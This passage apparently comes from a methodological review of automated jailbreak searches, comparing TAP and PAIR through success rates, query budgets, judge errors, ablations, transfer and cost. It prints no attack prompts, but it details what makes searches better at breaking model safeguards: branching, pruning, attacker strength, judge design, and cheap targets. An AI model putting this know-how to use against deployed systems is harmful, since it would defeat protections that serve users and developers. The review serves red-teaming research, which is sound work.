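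Dependence between attempts can be harder to notice. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that they had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a target at temperature zero, so the 100 responses amounted to a single attempt. They repeated the experiments at a higher temperature and recommend counting the distinct responses. Mehrotra and colleagues also set their targets to temperature zero where they could, so only new prompts gave them new chances.

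The independent model is still useful for comparing searches with different limits. If p is fixed, the mean number of queries divided by the success rate is 1/p, whatever the limit. On Claude 3 Opus, PAIR succeeded on 24% of goals with a mean of 55.0 queries, or 229 queries per jailbreak. TAP used 194 queries per jailbreak. Its success rate was two and a half times as high, but most of that advantage could have come from longer searches. On GPT-4o, PAIR used 52 queries per jailbreak and TAP used 17, so longer searches can't explain the difference. Because goals vary in difficulty, the ratio normally rises as searches get longer, so TAP's lower ratio on Claude is somewhat more impressive than it looks.

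### When branching should beat fresh starts

Branching is worthwhile when the next rewrite of a kept prompt is more likely to succeed than a fresh prompt for the same goal. How much more likely it has to be depends on how many queries the search uses on one line of rewrites.

Suppose a fresh prompt succeeds 2% of the time. One fresh prompt in five is promising, meaning that if it fails, each rewrite succeeds 8% of the time. Rewrites of the others succeed 1% of the time. The tester has 40 queries and spends the first ten on fresh prompts. These rates are invented. The table shows the calculated chance of at least one success.

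| Use of the other 30 queries | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 more fresh prompts | 55% |
| 30 rewrites of one prompt chosen at random | 50% |
| 3 rewrites of each of the ten prompts | 60% |
| 30 rewrites of one prompt with a 50% chance of being promising | 66% |
| 30 rewrites of one promising prompt, if there is one | 88% |

A rewrite of a randomly chosen prompt succeeds 2.4% of the time on average, which is better than a fresh prompt. Yet using all 30 queries to rewrite one random prompt does worse than using them on fresh prompts, because if that prompt is a dead end, so are all its rewrites. Spreading the rewrites over all ten prompts removes most of that risk. A larger width therefore protects against bad selection, but it uses queries on weaker prompts when the selection is good.

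For concentration on one prompt to beat fresh starts in this example, the chosen prompt has to be promising at least 30% of the time. That gives a rough standard for the judge. Let g be the share of promising prompts, and let the judge give high scores to a share a of them and a share c of the rest. A prompt with a high score is then promising with probability

$$\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)c}.$$

With g = 20% and a = 90%, this probability is 69% if the judge gives high scores to a tenth of the dead ends, and the search succeeds 77% of the time. If the judge gives high scores to half of them, the probability is 31% and the search does barely better than fresh starts. A real tree selects again after every round, so it can recover from some mistakes, and rewriting a prompt repeatedly may improve it further. But later selections can also discard a promising line the search had already found.

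If a target refuses almost everything in the same words, nearly every response should score 1, so a equals c and choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. *Fair ASR* suggests something similar for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that picks strategies based on the target's responses. It did badly against the gpt-oss models, possibly because their refusals are so uniform. Branching should therefore help most on targets that sometimes give partial answers, and least where every failure looks alike or where the first few prompts usually work, which leaves little to gain.

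### False successes

Published error rates for judges mostly concern a different decision, whether a response counts as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared their six judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 100 responses. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 16% of the failures and missed 7% of the jailbreaks, while Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7% and missed 47%. If a judge missed 47% of a search's successes at random, the search would need nearly twice as many queries before the judge recognised one.

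A judge's false positives inflate results much more on hard targets, where real jailbreaks are rarer. If each query has probability p of producing a real jailbreak and v of producing a false one, the share of reported successes that are real is p/(p + v). With v = 1%, that share is 83% when p is 5%, but only 33% when p is 0.5%.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 13% for GPT-4 as the judge. If that rate applied to every failed response, fewer than 2% of searches would get through 30 failures without a false success. But TAP's searches against Llama-2-7B sent 3,320 queries in total, and only two of the searches ended with a score of 10. The false positives must come mainly from responses that are harder to classify than a plain refusal, such as partial or evasive answers. A tree search is also most likely to branch from those responses.

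## The original comparison with linear refinement

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against PAIR on nine chat models, and TAP had a higher success rate on all of them. They ran the first experiments in late 2023 and added Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as those models came out. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results are useful for comparing the two methods but not for judging how vulnerable today's models are.

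The goals were the AdvBench Subset, a set of 50 harmful requests in 32 categories. Chao and colleagues had picked them from the 520 requests in AdvBench because the full set is repetitive (24 of its requests ask for bomb-building instructions). Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, and only a score of 10 counted as a success. PAIR ran with 20 streams of three rounds. The third method was GCG, which can attack only the two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2. The GCG results come from the PAIR paper.

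The table gives the results for TAP and PAIR. The query counts are means over all 50 goals, including failures. In the last two columns, people rather than GPT-4 rated the responses.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP, human rating | PAIR, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 0% |
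| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | 42% | 22% |

The largest gap is on GPT-4-Turbo, where TAP succeeded on nearly twice as many goals with fewer than half the queries. TAP used fewer queries partly because it failed less often, since each failed PAIR search should use all 60 of its queries. But TAP also seems to have needed fewer queries when it succeeded. If PAIR's failures took 60 queries each, its successes averaged about 31. TAP's successes can't have averaged more than 27, even if its failures used no queries.

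### Llama-2 and Claude 3 Opus

On Llama-2-7B, TAP found jailbreaks for only two of the 50 goals, and PAIR found none. GCG succeeded on 54% using far more queries, so the poor results of the two black-box methods don't mean the model was safe. Mehrotra and colleagues also tried prompts written by hand and found that Llama-2 prioritized refusing over following instructions. For instance, it refused even when instructed not to use negative words. Uniform refusals also give a tree search little basis for choosing which branches to keep, as discussed in the previous section.

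An early version of the TAP paper concluded that more capable models are easier to break, because TAP did so much better on the GPT models and PaLM-2 than on Llama-2. Later results count against this, since Claude 3 Opus was far more capable than GPT-3.5 but harder to jailbreak. Developers train their models to refuse differently, so a comparison across companies can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

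TAP used fewer queries than PAIR on six of the nine targets. It used slightly more on Llama-2 and Gemini Pro, and more than twice as many on Claude.

### The judge and the human raters

The same GPT-4 scores guided each search and determined the reported success rate. Such a search tends to find responses that the judge overrates as well as real jailbreaks, and the automatic grading would not distinguish between them. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that the judge had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 0%.

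The researchers checked the results by rating the final responses themselves, following guidelines from an earlier jailbreak study by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. For the first six targets, they mixed the responses together and hid both the method and the target. They rated the responses from the three models added later separately, but still hid the method. Hiding the method protects against favoring TAP, though raters from outside the team would have been better.

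TAP still leads on every target, but its lead is smaller on seven of the nine. On GPT-4-Turbo, for example, it shrinks from 40 percentage points to 18. The lead stays at 4 points on Llama-2 and grows from 16 to 26 on GPT-4o. Averaged over the nine targets, it shrinks from about 20 points to 13.

The ratings also show that many of the successes the judge counted were doubtful. On PaLM-2, GPT-4 accepted 49 of TAP's searches and the human raters accepted 35, so the raters must have rejected at least 14 of the 49. On Claude 3 Opus, the totals imply that they rejected at least 9 of TAP's 30 successes and at least 1 of PAIR's 12. TAP's long searches on Claude could explain this difference if each extra query gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, but with numbers this small, the difference could also be random.

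The errors go in the other direction too. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4-Turbo rises from 44% to 58% under human rating, so people accepted responses for at least seven goals on which GPT-4 had never given a 10. This is hard to reconcile with a false negative rate of 0%. The raters may have used a looser standard than the judge, which was supposed to reserve its top score for a full and direct answer. If so, PAIR kept searching after it had produced responses that people would accept, and its query count on this target is also too high by the human standard.

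### How much fifty goals can establish

With only 50 goals, each goal accounts for two percentage points, and chance can shift a success rate by ten points or more. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for the two targets where TAP had its largest leads, calculated from the published rates using Wilson's method for the rates and Newcombe's method for the differences.

| Comparison | TAP | PAIR | TAP's lead in points |
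|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4 as judge | 84% (71–92) | 44% (31–58) | 40 (21–55) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, human rating | 76% (63–86) | 58% (44–71) | 18 (0–35) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 123 held-out goals, GPT-4 as judge | 85% (78–90) | 52% (43–61) | 33 (22–43) |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 as judge | 60% (46–72) | 24% (14–37) | 36 (17–52) |
| Claude 3 Opus, human rating | 42% (29–56) | 22% (13–35) | 20 (2–37) |

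When GPT-4 is the judge, TAP's lead on either model is unlikely to be due to chance. Under human rating, the interval for its lead on GPT-4-Turbo just reaches zero. By the same calculation, the human-rated intervals for individual targets clearly exclude zero only for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. But TAP is ahead on all nine targets, which would be surprising if the methods were equally good. The nine results share the same goals and attacker, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent experiments would be.

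These intervals treat the two methods' results as separate samples. Because both methods attempted the same goals, a goal-by-goal comparison would probably give narrower intervals for the difference. That comparison requires knowing which goals each method failed on, which the published percentages don't show.

The third row gives results on held-out goals, which test whether the researchers had tuned TAP to the original 50. After finishing their other experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues had an uncensored open model write new requests based on the old ones, and checked by hand that each fitted its category. They kept 123 and ran both methods on the seven targets other than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. On average, TAP did about as well as before, although its success rate rose from 76% to 90% on GPT-3.5 and fell from 98% to 91% on PaLM-2. On the new goals, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR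 on GPT-3.5 (90% against 73%), GPT-4 (89% against 60%) and Llama-2 (6% against 1%).

However, the new goals closely resemble the old ones. The model was told to rephrase existing requests, and it used only categories with at least three goals. With 50 goals in 32 categories, at most nine categories can be that large if each goal belongs to just one. The test is therefore good evidence that TAP wasn't fitted to particular wordings, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of request. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the test doesn't address the doubts about judging.

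### Were the query limits comparable?

Mehrotra and colleagues chose TAP's settings so that it would send about as many queries as PAIR. According to an early version of the paper, the off-topic test removed around half of the prompts in each round, and at that rate the two methods' maximum numbers of queries would be similar. But PAIR stopped at 60 queries, as its mean of exactly 60.0 on Llama-2 confirms, and TAP could send many more.

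The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the test removes exactly half of the candidates, TAP sends 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries in the first four rounds. Each later round rewrites ten prompts into 40 candidates and sends 20 of them. A search that runs all ten rounds sends 150 queries, two and a half times PAIR's limit.

The effect of TAP's extra queries depends on the target. On GPT-4-Turbo, they can't account for all of TAP's lead over PAIR, at least by GPT-4's scoring. TAP used 1,125 queries in total on this model, so at most 18 of its 42 successes can have needed more than 60 queries, because 19 would have taken at least 1,159. TAP therefore found jailbreaks for at least 24 goals within PAIR's limit of 60 queries, and probably for a good deal more, while PAIR found 22.

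On Claude 3 Opus, the same calculation can't rule out that all 30 of TAP's successes came after the sixtieth query, because TAP used 5,810 queries in total. The published averages are therefore not enough to determine whether TAP would have beaten PAIR on Claude with a limit of 60 queries, or whether PAIR would have caught up with a limit of 150.

### Was PAIR run fairly?

The comparison with PAIR is only fair if PAIR was run properly. This can be partly checked, because Chao and colleagues had already published results for PAIR on the same 50 goals, and five of the targets appear in both papers.

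| Target | PAIR success, Chao and colleagues | PAIR success, Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 86% |

Mehrotra and colleagues reasonably attribute the differences to randomness in the attacker and to changes in the targets or the judge over time. The averages over the five models are 61% and 59%, so PAIR did about as well in their tests as in its designers' tests.

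PAIR's query counts were higher than in the original paper, mostly because the new means included failures. On GPT-4, PAIR also needed more queries when it succeeded. Its published average for successes was 16.6 queries. In the later experiment, 20 failures at 60 queries each would account for 1,200 of the 1,980 queries sent, leaving an average of 26 for each of the 30 successes.

On Vicuna, PAIR's mean rose from 14.7 queries on the original goals to 26.1 on the held-out goals, even though its success rate rose to 99%. The held-out goals don't seem to have been harder, because TAP's mean fell slightly, from 11.8 to 10.1. The way the program counted parallel streams might explain PAIR's increase, though this is only a guess. If the program sent a prompt from each of the 20 streams and counted all of them before checking for a success, every PAIR search would have used at least 20 queries.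 This would make PAIR look less efficient without changing its success rate. It would hardly affect TAP on easy targets, because TAP sends at most four prompts in its first round.

PAIR's result on Gemini Pro has a more definite problem. A success rate of 81% is impossible with 50 goals, since 40 successes make 80% and 41 make 82%. The mean of 11.3 queries is also too low, because if 19% of the searches failed after 60 queries each, the failures alone would add 11.4 to the mean. Perhaps some runs were missing, or this mean covers only successes. On the held-out goals, PAIR succeeded on 92% with a mean of 30.1 queries, which fits a limit of 60. The original result is therefore not good evidence that PAIR needed fewer queries than TAP on Gemini.

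The attacker's low top-p value of 0.1 could also have affected the comparison. Chao and colleagues used 0.9, which allows much more varied wording. Mehrotra and colleagues state that they kept PAIR's original settings, so it isn't clear whether PAIR ran at 0.1 or 0.9 in their experiments. At 0.1, PAIR's 20 streams would have started more alike than its designers intended. The similar success rates in the two papers suggest that any harm was limited, but it would still have been worth running both methods at both values.

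### Transfer and cost

A prompt found against one model sometimes works on another, so someone could search against a cheap model and send only the finished prompts to an expensive one. Mehrotra and colleagues sent the successful prompts from each target to the other models and found that TAP's prompts often transferred, except to Llama-2.

The scoring rule makes the exact rates hard to trust. GPT-4's scores varied slightly between runs, so it scored each response ten times, and the transfer counted as successful if any score was a 10. If a judge has a 13% chance of wrongly accepting a failed response each time and its scores are independent, it will accept that response at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Repeated scores of the same response are far from independent, so the actual inflation must be smaller, but the rule can only raise the rates.

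Chao and colleagues had run a similar test with PAIR, giving each response a single score. Of the prompts they found against GPT-4, 60% also worked on Vicuna, 43% on GPT-3.5 and 27% on PaLM-2, but none worked on the two Claude models. Only 6% of the prompts found against Vicuna worked on GPT-4, so searching against an easy model is a poor way to get prompts for a harder one.

A method can have a higher transfer rate without writing better prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that PAIR may succeed mainly on goals that are easy on every model, which would make its prompts more likely to transfer. A method that also solves difficult goals adds prompts that are less likely to work on other models, so its transfer rate can fall even if it finds more prompts that transfer. A fair comparison would include only goals that both methods solved.

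With GPT-4 as the judge, TAP cost less than $3 per goal on each of the six commercial models for which Mehrotra and colleagues give a price, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All 50 goals would therefore have cost under $150 per model. The cost per jailbreak is higher because some searches fail. On Claude 3 Opus, it was less than $5 per success accepted by GPT-4, or less than about $7 per success accepted by the human raters.

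These results don't show which part of TAP caused its lead. Separating the effects of branching, pruning and longer searches requires runs with branching or pruning removed.

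## Experiments that remove or replace one part of the search

Mehrotra and colleagues removed or replaced one part of TAP at a time and tested each version against GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest commercial model when they ran the experiments. They used the same 50 goals and the same attacker, Vicuna-13B, throughout. GPT-4 graded the final responses, even when a different judge had guided the search. The last row of the table repeats PAIR's result on the same target.

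| Version | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic test | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, 40 chains per goal | 48% | 33.1 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 86% | 23.4 |
| Shorter attacker instructions | 82% | 35.0 |
| Llama Guard as judge, no off-topic test | 26% | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge and off-topic test | 4% | 4.4 |
| Refusal-phrase check as judge, no off-topic test | 4% | 5.6 |
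| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

### The off-topic test

Without the off-topic test, TAP used more than twice as many queries, as expected. Its success rate also fell, which is harder to explain because removing a filter doesn't stop TAP from sending good prompts.

Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this result to off-topic prompts crowding out useful ones. In the paper's introduction, they describe this version as having no pruning, but it still pruned by score, so at most ten prompts could continue to the next round. If a round produced more than ten off-topic prompts, they could fill all ten places and leave the search with nothing useful to rewrite.

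Off-topic prompts are unlikely to fill all ten places, however. Suppose a late round has 40 candidates, half of them off topic, and the target refuses the other half outright. All 40 should then score 1, and the program picks ten arbitrarily. On average, five of the ten will be off topic, leaving the search at half its intended width. The chance that all ten are off topic is about 0.02%, and it is still under 4% if 30 of the 40 candidates are off topic. More probably, off-topic prompts weaken the search gradually by taking some of the places in every round. The loss can build up because their rewrites tend to be off topic too. An on-topic prompt that draws a partial answer scores above 1 and ranks above them, so off-topic prompts should do the most harm on targets that refuse outright.

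The difference in success is only six goals, and its 95% interval runs from −4 to 28 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The saving in queries is much clearer, since TAP used 27 per jailbreak with the test and 77 without it.

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, removed a similar test from a different kind of system. They used a tree of conversations to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Their program discards branches that drift off topic or contain malformed attacker output. Once trained, the attacker works without a tree. They tested it on 200 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

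| Filters used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76% |
| Format only | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Topic only | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 66% |
| Neither | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51% |

Removing both filters caused a 25-point drop, more than the sum of the 7- and 11-point drops from removing each one alone. Perhaps when one filter is removed, the other still catches some of the bad branches it would have removed. These results support filtering, but they probably overstate its value for TAP, because a bad branch in training also becomes bad training data, while TAP's attacker doesn't learn from one goal to the next. Filters can also make an attack less effective. One other attack succeeded more often without its harmfulness filter.

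### Branching

TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% when it generated one rewrite per prompt instead of four. The 95% interval for the difference is 18 to 51 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that branching is crucial to TAP's success rate. However, their run without branching was a poor substitute for linear refinement.

A chain without branches sends at most ten queries, far fewer than a tree can. To compensate, Mehrotra and colleagues ran 40 separate chains for each goal and counted the goal as a success if any chain worked. A failed goal would have used 400 queries if every chain had run for all ten rounds, but the mean over all goals was 33.1 queries.

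That mean limits how long the chains can have lasted. At 33.1 queries per goal, the 50 goals took 1,655 queries in total, and 26 of the goals failed. Even if each of the 24 successes took only one query, the failed goals averaged at most 1,631 / 26, or about 63 queries each. With 40 chains per goal, that is fewer than 1.6 queries per chain.

The calculation assumes that the mean includes every query on all 50 goals, as the paper's other means do, and that each failed goal used all 40 chains. The mean can't be per chain, because one chain can't send 33 queries.

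The chains probably ended at their first off-topic prompt, because a chain has no other rewrites to continue from. If half of the prompts are off topic, a chain sends one query on average, so a failed goal uses about 40 queries. Each successful goal would then use about 26, which is plausible. Formatting failures by the attacker could also have ended some chains.

If this is right, half of the 40 chains sent no queries to the target, and half of the queries that were sent were opening prompts, written without any feedback. The attacker's narrow sampling settings would also have made many of those opening prompts similar. The experiment therefore shows that a tree beats many very short chains, but it does not show whether a tree beats chains that are allowed to continue.

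A better control would let the attacker try again from the same history whenever the test rejected its prompt. Every chain could then run for ten rounds, and the experimenter could add chains until the chains together had used as many queries as the tree. Mehrotra and colleagues don't report such a run.

Comparing PAIR with a version of TAP that lacks the off-topic test avoids this problem, because neither method filters its prompts. This version of TAP succeeded on 72% of goals with a mean of 55.4 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with a mean of 47.1. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate is 9 to 45 percentage points. This version of TAP also used fewer queries per jailbreak, 77 compared with 107. These results are better evidence that branching helps, although part of the difference in success rate could still come from TAP's higher query limit.

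Mehrotra and colleagues say that the off-topic test and branching each improve on PAIR when used alone. Their evidence for the test is the no-branching run, which succeeded on two more goals than PAIR and used fewer queries. A difference of two goals is far too small to establish that the test raises the success rate.

Guo and colleagues compared a tree with separate conversations more directly. They kept both filters and trained one attacker on branching conversations and another on unbranched ones. Branching raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points across the three targets.

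They also measured how similar the training conversations were using Self-BLEU, a score for shared wording that is lower when texts are more varied. The score was 0.55 without branching, 0.22 with two branches per turn and 0.16 with four, which supports Mehrotra and colleagues' argument that branching reduces repetition. With eight branches it rose to 0.27, as the attacker began to produce near-duplicates.

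### The judge as a stopping rule

Changing the judge lowered TAP's success rate far more than removing branching or the off-topic test. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the rate fell from 84% to 4% on GPT-4-Turbo, from 76% to 4% on GPT-3.5 and from 98% to 14% on Vicuna. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 judge wrongly labeled attempts as jailbreaks, which stopped the search too early.

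The query counts fit this explanation. Searches against GPT-4-Turbo ended after an average of 4.4 queries, and the first round alone can use four. At that rate, GPT-3.5 must have judged nearly a quarter of the responses it scored to be jailbreaks, almost always wrongly. The check for refusal phrases failed in the same way.

Llama Guard did better, with 26% on GPT-4-Turbo and 62% on Vicuna. Mehrotra and colleagues consider this promising for such a small model. Their program gave Llama Guard only the response, so it could assess whether the text was unsafe but not whether it answered the request. Llama Guard could therefore stop a search because of harmful text on the wrong subject. It could also miss real jailbreaks, as it often did in Chao and colleagues' test.

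The low number of queries suggests that false alarms were common here too. If every search that Llama Guard didn't stop had used the full 340 queries, Llama Guard would have stopped at least 77% of searches, about three times the share that GPT-4 accepted. Searches can also end early for other reasons, so there may have been fewer false alarms than this implies.

Each of these runs changed the off-topic test as well as the judge. GPT-3.5 ran the test itself when it was the judge, and the other two judges ran without one. But removing the test lowered success only to 72% when GPT-4 was the judge, so most of the drop must come from the judging. A few runs may also be missing. The 27% success rate against GPT-3.5 with Llama Guard as the judge isn't possible with 50 goals, and neither is the 4.2% that the paper's text gives for GPT-3.5 as the judge, but both fit 48 goals.

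### The strength of the attacker

TAP depended much less on the attacker's instructions. Mehrotra and colleagues tried a shorter version that left out the worked examples and dropped the note on what to improve from the output format. TAP succeeded on one fewer goal, which lowered its success rate to 82%, and its mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0. It still did much better than PAIR did with the full instructions. When Chao and colleagues removed the note from PAIR, it succeeded on eight fewer goals, so a tree search may depend less on the note, although the two experiments used different targets.

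*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports that the choice of attacker model matters more. The study covers more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers first fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would stop refusing to take part. This hardly changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, which the study used to measure general capability.

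The researchers tested each pairing on the first 50 goals in HarmBench with up to four attacks: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, and PAP. Crescendo works toward the goal over several turns of conversation. PAP rewrites the request once in each of 25 preset ways and uses no feedback. Each attack was allowed about 25 queries per goal.

Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro score. Stronger targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The study combines the two trends in one formula. Let a and t be the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions between 0 and 1, and let logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The capability gap δ and the predicted success rate are

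$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\delta+b.$$

The researchers fitted k and b separately for each target, using the most successful attack for each attacker-target pair. The median curve (k = 1.73, b = −0.79) predicts 31% success when attacker and target are equally capable. An attacker that scores 60% should succeed on 65% of goals against a target that scores 40%, but on only 10% if the scores are swapped.

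The same curve suggests how much TAP's original attacker, Vicuna-13B, may have limited its success rate. Vicuna scored about 25% on the exam after fine-tuning. Against a target that scores 50%, the formula predicts 6% success for Vicuna and 31% for an attacker as capable as the target. Replacing a weak attacker could therefore raise success by more than the 12 points that the off-topic test added on GPT-4-Turbo.

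The exam score is a rough measure of how well a model attacks or resists. The three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family predicted results on newer closed models quite well, but even a curve fitted to OpenAI's o3 alone explained only 29% of the variation in its success rates. Attackers' results correlated more strongly with the social science parts of the exam than with the science and engineering parts. The researchers suggest that persuasion may matter, but this is speculative because multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasiveness.

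Some of the pattern may also come from the simpler skill of following a format. An attempt counted as a failure if the attacker didn't put its prompt in the required format, and small models are more likely to make that mistake. The researchers repeated the PAIR experiments on ClearHarm, a set of more clearly harmful requests, and found higher success rates but the same general pattern.

TAP had the highest overall success rate of the four attacks, and PAIR also did better than Crescendo and PAP. This version of TAP had no off-topic test and didn't stop at its first success, so neither off-topic pruning nor early stopping can explain its lead over PAIR. Both methods are described as having 25 queries, which PAIR ran as five streams of five rounds. The published pseudocode includes an extra round for TAP, which would bring its total to 31 queries, so TAP may have had more queries than PAIR.

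PAP, which tries 25 different approaches without using feedback, did better than TAP on some of the best-protected targets. This fits the earlier argument that scores provide little guidance when a target refuses everything in much the same way, so a method that doesn't use them is at little disadvantage.

### Why the judge mattered in one study and not in the other

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also reports an experiment in which the judge's strength hardly affected PAIR's success. The researchers tested judges of different strengths with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. After each run, a separate classifier graded all 25 responses. The share of goals with at least one successful response barely changed between judges.

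Stronger judges did give higher success rates when the researchers counted only the prompt each judge ranked highest. They conclude that a search doesn't need an expensive judge, because a tester can pick out the successes afterwards.

The two experiments handled false alarms differently, which may explain why this result differs from TAP's collapse with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In TAP, a false alarm ends the search, and the failed prompt becomes the final answer. In the PAIR experiment, the program sent all 25 prompts whatever the judge decided, and a separate classifier graded them. A weak judge could still give the attacker bad feedback, but it couldn't prevent later attempts or keep a success from being counted.

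If responses are graded only after the search ends, the search uses its full budget even on goals it could have solved with the first prompt. A tester could instead have a cheap judge flag possible successes and a stronger one confirm them before the search stops. If GPT-3.5 accepts nearly a quarter of responses, GPT-4 would have to check only that quarter. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the main judge scores only the responses that pass a quick check for refusals.

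PAIR doesn't prune by score, so the PAIR experiment can't show whether TAP needs a good judge for the other task, choosing which prompts to rewrite.

### Selection by score

Mehrotra and colleagues didn't run TAP without score pruning. Their closest experiment removed the information that score pruning uses by having GPT-4 classify each response only as a jailbreak or not, instead of scoring it from 1 to 10. TAP succeeded on 86% of goals with a mean of 23.4 queries, almost the same as with the scores.

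A "yes" ends the search, so every prompt competing for a place in the next round has received a "no", and the program has to choose among them arbitrarily. The attacker still receives the target's response but no longer gets graded feedback. If selecting the highest-scoring prompts were responsible for much of TAP's success, this version should have done noticeably worse.

The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to 16 points. GPT-4 might also answer "yes" more readily than it gives a 10, so the successes counted for the yes-or-no version could include weaker responses.

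Another reason the scores might not have mattered on this target is that TAP discards prompts by score only when more than ten usable ones remain in a round. This can happen after 14 queries at the earliest, with three usable prompts in the first round and eleven in the second. If half of all candidates are off topic, it typically takes about 30 queries. The average search against GPT-4-Turbo used only 22.5 queries, so many searches probably succeeded before TAP discarded any prompts by score.

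The yes-or-no result is therefore weak evidence about score pruning in long searches. By the same reasoning, score pruning can't have contributed much to TAP's results on targets that TAP jailbreaks this quickly. Claude 3 Opus would have been a better target for this test, because the average search against it sent 116 queries.

Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that branching can help even when branches aren't selected by score. When their tree has too many branches, the program keeps a random subset of those that pass the filters. The tree's 9.8-point gain therefore didn't depend on ranking the branches, though it came from training an attacker rather than searching for a prompt.

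Some evidence points the other way. In the capability study, TAP's width was only two, so score pruning began right after the seven opening prompts, and TAP still did better than PAIR. That lead could come from branching, selection or the larger number of openings. *OrchJail* (2026), which attacks image-generating agents that call software tools, tests picking a rewrite at random instead of using the judge's ranking. The paper credits the ranking with steering the search toward promising candidates. However, the success rate was lowest when the researchers instead removed the attacker's guidance on how a prompt's wording affects the agent's tool calls.

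*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* argues that yes-or-no judgments give a tree search too little information. Its search explores the target's possible responses piece by piece, so its judge has to assess unfinished text. The beginning of a response may be promising without yet being a jailbreak, and a "no" would not show this. The argument applies less strongly to TAP, whose judge receives a response to a complete prompt. It would apply more if the target often gave partial answers, because a score could distinguish them from refusals.

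### Experience from earlier goals

TAP starts a new tree for every goal and keeps nothing from previous ones. Two newer methods retain what they learn, and their designers tested how much this helps. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that stores successful approaches and updates the collection as it works. The researchers ran it on 150 goals against Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. Within 20 attempts per goal, the full method succeeded on 90% of goals. A reduced version that refined each tree independently succeeded on 21%, and another that used the stored attacks without guidance succeeded on 25%.

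The gap is far too large to be due to chance with 150 goals. On this target, knowing what had worked before apparently saved many more attempts than tree search could alone. A tester with only one goal wouldn't have this advantage, because it depends on learning from other goals.

In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested whether a tree is a useful way to organise what a program learns about which of 36 attack strategies work best on a target. In one version the strategies form a hierarchy, so a success with one also makes the program more likely to try related ones. In the other they form a flat list, and the program learns about each separately. With ten queries for each of 52 goals, the hierarchy did at least as well as the list on five of six targets. This supports sharing feedback between related strategies. It has little bearing on whether TAP should write four rewrites or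 one, because the tree in *TRAP* groups strategies and doesn't branch from individual prompts.

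## Independent benchmarks that leave each method its own settings

Mehrotra and colleagues, who designed TAP, also ran the experiments in which it beat PAIR. The capability study described above ran both methods too, but cut each to about 25 queries. Three other groups have compared the two methods without trying to equalise their budgets. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attacks on 33 models. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used TAP and PAIR as baselines for its own attack. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks with questions about 76 types of crime, based mainly on Californian law.

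| Experiment | Models guiding the search | Final judge | Goals | Search limits | Targets on which each method led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Vicuna-13B as attacker, GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 | 50 | TAP: branching 4, width 10, depth 10; PAIR: 20 streams of 3 rounds | TAP 9, PAIR 0 |
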